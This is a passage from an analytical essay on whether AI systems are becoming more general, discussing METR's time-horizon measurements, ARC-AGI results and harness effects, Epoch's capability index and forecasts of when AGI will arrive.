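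Bar-Hillel would have recognised this pattern from the ambiguous words that translation programs failed to resolve. If a language model's failures are also concentrated in particular tasks, then raising its success rate from 50 to 80 per cent requires learning tasks it can't yet do, as well as making fewer slips. The evidence doesn't show that models will never learn these tasks. In translation, a change of method eventually solved many of the hard cases.

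METR's estimates also show whether the 80% horizon is keeping up with the 50% horizon. In the next table, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the older suite and the rest from the newer one. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, before it lowered its estimate of the model's 50% horizon to 12 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
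| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

In METR's original study, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled nearly eight times and the 80% horizon almost seven. By Mythos Preview, both had doubled about the same number of times since GPT-4. The ratio between them varies from model to model, as one would expect from so few tasks, but it has not steadily worsened. So far, models have reached a given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, but the two horizons have grown at about the same pace.

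The delay is still considerable. From four hours, the 80% horizon needs 5.4 doublings to reach a working month, which takes 16 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. Ord used the seven-month doubling time of 2025 to calculate that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and that each further "nine" (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take two more years. On these figures, a developer at 90% who thinks the job is nearly finished would be committing the 80% fallacy, because going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 99% to 99.9%. Each step may also take more effort than the last, even if it takes the same time. A company that doubles its spending every year spends four times as much on each two-year step as on the one before.

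These figures for very high reliability are guesses that depend on the assumed shape of a curve. Ord's half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, drawn through the same two measured points, gives about seven seconds. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data for 95% or 99%, and he is right that a 50% horizon doesn't address reliability. But according to Ord, METR's human testers completed only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a 50% success rate is a higher standard than it sounds.

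### Benchmark hours and office minutes

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. He concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because much paid programming consists of well-defined tasks that a program can check. But his objection does apply to any generalisation from these tasks to work as a whole.

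The size of the gap can now be measured. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts these rates for ambiguous or impossible requests and calculates that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths he projected from general capability scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

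Part of this difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the projections three or four times too long. If that gap were constant, it would delay the forecasts by only about two doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the chart can't be used to predict when real research will be automated. However, people probably give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length even while the models get better. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to rule out this explanation.

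METR has begun to test the gap directly. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker where the work required judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

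The difference plausibly arises because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can calculate one when a program runs correctly or a proof is valid. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction is good. Developers might find a substitute for such a check, as they did when they trained models on people's rankings of answers, or judgement may improve as a by-product of other training. Until one of these has clearly happened, the horizon on checkable tasks leaves out the judgement that the goal requires.

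The case for scaling can become a first-step fallacy when it moves from software tasks to general intelligence. A forecaster who says that models will soon complete month-long software tasks is extending a measured trend, and may get the date wrong without reasoning badly. Concluding that general intelligence will arrive at the same time requires the further assumption that software tasks and everything else lie on one continuum. Dreyfus objected to this assumption in 1965. It has more support now because language models handle so many kinds of task, but the length of the tasks on METR's chart is not further evidence for it.

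### Is scaling enough?

In November 2026, several people who study the risks of AI forecast very short timelines. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, as expecting an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and also called for far more concrete evidence. Both rely mainly on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Mother Jones, even among people with such fears, the consensus was that the extreme dangers were more likely a few years away.

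Leaders of the AI companies also rely on that feedback, though some are more guarded about its size. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. OpenAI aims to have built an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the prospect seriously enough that he has asked the whole industry to slow down. These people know the unpublished results better than outsiders do, but they run companies whose value depends on what investors expect.

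The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76 per cent of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey took place before most of the results discussed here, and "current approaches" have changed since then. It is evidence that experts never generally agreed on the continuum, but weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

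Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a system that produces one token after another does not plan. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data, make abstract predictions about what will happen, and use them to choose actions. Like Dreyfus's remark about strides the opposite way, this is a claim that research is heading in the wrong direction. The success of robots that first learned from images and text counts against the strongest form of that claim.

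Marcus accepts that recent models are much better at programming, but thinks much of the improvement came from symbolic tools attached to them, such as programs that run and check code, and not from larger networks. If he is right, METR's curve combines results from several methods and can't show that scaling one of them is enough. Ord considers reinforcement learning an expensive way to make progress, because a model may work through a long task and learn little more than whether it succeeded.

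Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought models lacked several things, including the ability to keep learning from experience. He also cited his experience at Tesla, where a demonstration that worked 90% of the time was only the beginning, and each further nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) took about as much work as the last. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once a leading advocate of scaling, said a month later that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models still generalised much worse than people.

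Karpathy and Sutskever expect general intelligence to need new ideas, but neither thinks it is out of reach. An advocate of scaling could reply that researchers have kept finding new ideas. Models that reason before they answer appeared in 2024, and METR's curve became steeper. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted for more than fifty years while engineers repeatedly changed how they made chips. A trend can continue after the method that started it is replaced, if people keep finding new methods. But the forecast then depends on how quickly people will find them, which can't be calculated from a scaling law.

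## Have AI systems become more general as they improved?

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus expected that machines would succeed at tasks researchers chose but would not become correspondingly more general. METR's time horizon doesn't help much in checking this, because it measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not their variety. A better check is to give a system tasks that neither it nor its developers could prepare for.

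### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, worked out the reasoning behind such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it acquires new skills, and identified intelligence with that efficiency. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and could probably learn other things too. A chess program, however, may owe its skill entirely to the intelligence of its programmers. Anyone who calls the program a step towards general intelligence because it plays well is making an inference that works only for people.

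Chollet turned this into a formula. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and ways of learning them, it averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

G / (P + E)

- G is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system met while learning.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had at the start.
- E is the relevant experience it needed to reach a given level of skill.

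Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, and G is the same for both. If the first needed 10 units of priors and experience and the second needed 1,000, the ratio is 100 times higher for the first. Chollet defined these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, and no general method can compute that length. Nobody can therefore apply the formula directly, but it shows what a test should control.

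Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A program that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, to new cases of a known task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, because it would have to cope with situations its designers had not foreseen. People go further and handle entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably did not yet generalise broadly. He did not think a benchmark made up of many tasks could show that a system did, since developers would know the tasks in advance and could train for each of them.

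### Grids and games

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. They rose when developers built models that reason at length before answering.

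ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. In May 2025 the best language models scored about 3 per cent. The winner of that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, scored 24 per cent (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of about 95 per cent in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

Part of this gain may come from training on puzzles similar to those in the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third test, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that they believed leading models had overfitted to the first two, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the correct solutions. The puzzles represent each colour as a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning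 identified 3 as green, which is correct for ARC puzzles but appeared nowhere in the prompt. The model had evidently been trained on such puzzles, though this doesn't show how much of its score depended on them.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation gave the private games different mechanics from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. It says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers completed each one the first time they encountered it, but an average person would not score 100 per cent.

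The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Taking fewer earns at most a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that completes the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

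When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A system would get about that score by finishing only the opening level, at human efficiency, in one game out of thirteen. Yet that spring's models were already doing well on the coloured grids. Dreyfus would have predicted this kind of gap between a practised task and a new one, but it closed quickly.

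| Test | Date | System and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best language models | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figure | about 95% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, verified by ARC Prize | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, official test at release | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
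| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard software | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 100% |

### Why one model has two scores

The two scores for each Astra model come from different test software, or harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, so the model loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI designed these features for its products in general.

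Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored under the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Forgetting what it had worked out probably accounts for most of the points the model lost under the standard harness, since it could work out the same games when it kept its train of thought.

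Memory may also have contributed to the low scores earlier in the year. In July OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games when, by the company's account, it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the poor performance to the same two features being off. So it is misleading to compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent Sol scored under the standard harness, as many news reports did. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is a fairer measure of progress.

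A harness can raise scores by supplying human ideas about the games. The foundation found that Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without help and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built, but it scored zero on another game with or without the harness. OpenAI's features supply no such ideas, so the adapter score of 99.9 per cent fairly reflects what the whole product can do. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

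Under the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of the levels. But the number of actions measures only E in Chollet's ratio, the experience gained during the test. It leaves out P, everything the model learned from training on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The designers tried to make that knowledge useless by avoiding words, familiar symbols and known games. If they succeeded, the result is strong evidence of an ability to learn new things efficiently, but the number of actions can't show whether training on similar games still raised the score.

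ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has this ability, and it had said before the result that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more sharply that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

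The objection is reasonable, but it applies to low scores as well as high ones. If these games test only a narrow skill, then scoring under 1 per cent in March did not show that models lacked general intelligence. The history of the three tests is better evidence than any one score. Models took five years to do well on the first test and no more than about a year on the second, and a model passed 60 per cent on the third within six months. If success on one format did not carry over to others, there would be no reason to expect faster progress on later ones. However, developers may have put more effort into each new test, so the trend is not conclusive.

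### Do gains in different fields come together?

A more general system should improve in many fields at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about forty benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

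where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores, which lets it compare models that took different tests. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

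The rise in the index shows that models have improved on the tests overall, but not that their performance has become more even across them. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and steepness. A model that scores 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gets the same index as a model that scores 50 per cent on both, because the best-fitting prediction for either model is 50 per cent on each benchmark. The method assumes a single underlying capability and can't by itself show whether one exists.

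Studies suggest that one general capability explains much, but not all, of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that the best single combination of benchmarks accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors (reasoning, comprehension and predicting text) to describe how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern in more recent scores. Some models, most notably Anthropic's Claude models, were good at using tools over many steps but weaker at mathematics and at interpreting images.

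Scores in reading, mathematics and programming share a common factor, which is a real change from the single-purpose programs that Dreyfus examined. But developers know which benchmarks matter to customers, and if they prepare every new model for all of them, the scores will rise together even if the models don't improve at anything else.

One way to check whether AI systems have become more general is to replace familiar test questions with secret ones. In October 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index of model quality with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of per cent, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The drop fits the suspicion that some models had been trained for the old tests, though they may also have already been worse at ambiguous questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon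 led the new index but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and three other models at knowledge work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

OpenAI's next release was another uneven advance. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments and 6.2 points higher on projects in consulting, finance and design. But both figures come from OpenAI, as does the second test. On Artificial Analysis's index of programming agents, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53, the same as its predecessor, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

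Users found Astra 6.2 more uneven than its scores suggest. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi collected enthusiastic reports from people with hard mathematical problems, but most of the reactions were negative. He concluded that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. At Every, a company whose thirty staff try new models on their own work, nobody who tested it went back to it. Epoch's index nevertheless put it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Opinions from the first days after a release are weak evidence, but an index of this kind would not detect the fault these users describe.

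Models have also improved at judging what someone wants, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by telling the essential from the inessential. OpenAI tested its models on everyday requests, such as planning meals or finding a kindergarten, using marking schemes that users helped to write. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months later, scored 80 per cent. The test leaves out some of the difficulty of judging what someone wants, because people had already spelled out the tasks and what counted as a good answer.

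### Research without an answer key

Research is a harder test of generality because nobody has decided in advance what a good result looks like. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

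Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. But the pattern matches METR's finding that models are weaker where the work requires judgement.

There is now at least one attempt to test such judgement directly, a benchmark called TasteVal that is meant to measure taste in choosing experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on it. Zvi thought it might instead measure the ability to design experiments, and warned that the model may have seen some of the answers. A benchmark with fixed answers also has the weakness Dreyfus saw in STUDENT's algebra problems, which is that someone has already made sure a right answer exists.

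In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But on tasks lasting four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of the runs that OpenAI counted as successful. The runs with intervention show what a person and a model can do together, which is how Bar-Hillel wanted translation to be done. They are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because a single well-timed correction may supply the judgement that the rest of the work depends on.

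Two months later, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, as Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When OpenAI introduced that level in 2025, it likened reaching it to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant would be very useful, but it wouldn't need to be able to choose what to research.

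If AI could do a researcher's whole job, research should speed up dramatically. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR estimated that the company's pace had about doubled in a year, but it did not attribute all of that speed-up to AI, so the two findings are compatible. Even a large speed-up would not require general intelligence, since a tool can save researchers a lot of time by doing their programming.

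Mathematics is the field where machines have come closest to independent discoveries. If mathematicians accept the proof that OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol, the result would be a good candidate for the important new theorem that Simon predicted a computer would discover by 1967. But mathematics is also a field where computers can check the results.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. ARC Prize has also admitted that it underestimated AI models.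 It had expected them to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved, but GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many.

Elon Musk made the opposite mistake in April 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In March 2026 the leading models could hardly get past the opening levels of games that members of the public had completed. Memory settings may explain part of that failure, but a system smarter than every human should be able to take adequate notes.

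FRI's more recent panel still expects AGI to take decades. In the survey FRI published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That criticism is fair for benchmark forecasts, but it applies to the date of AGI only to the extent that benchmark scores and general ability rise together. Someone who doubts that they do could be badly wrong about next year's scores and still be right about 2050.

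Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave much earlier dates. In July 2026 its median was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a fully general one. It defines each by a list of tests that a single system must pass. The weaker list includes questions like Levesque's about the trophy and the suitcase, a mathematics exam for school leavers and an old video game. The stronger list adds tests such as assembling a complicated model car with a robot. Passing either list takes more breadth than passing a single benchmark, but developers know every test in advance, so a system could pass them all without being good at learning anything new.
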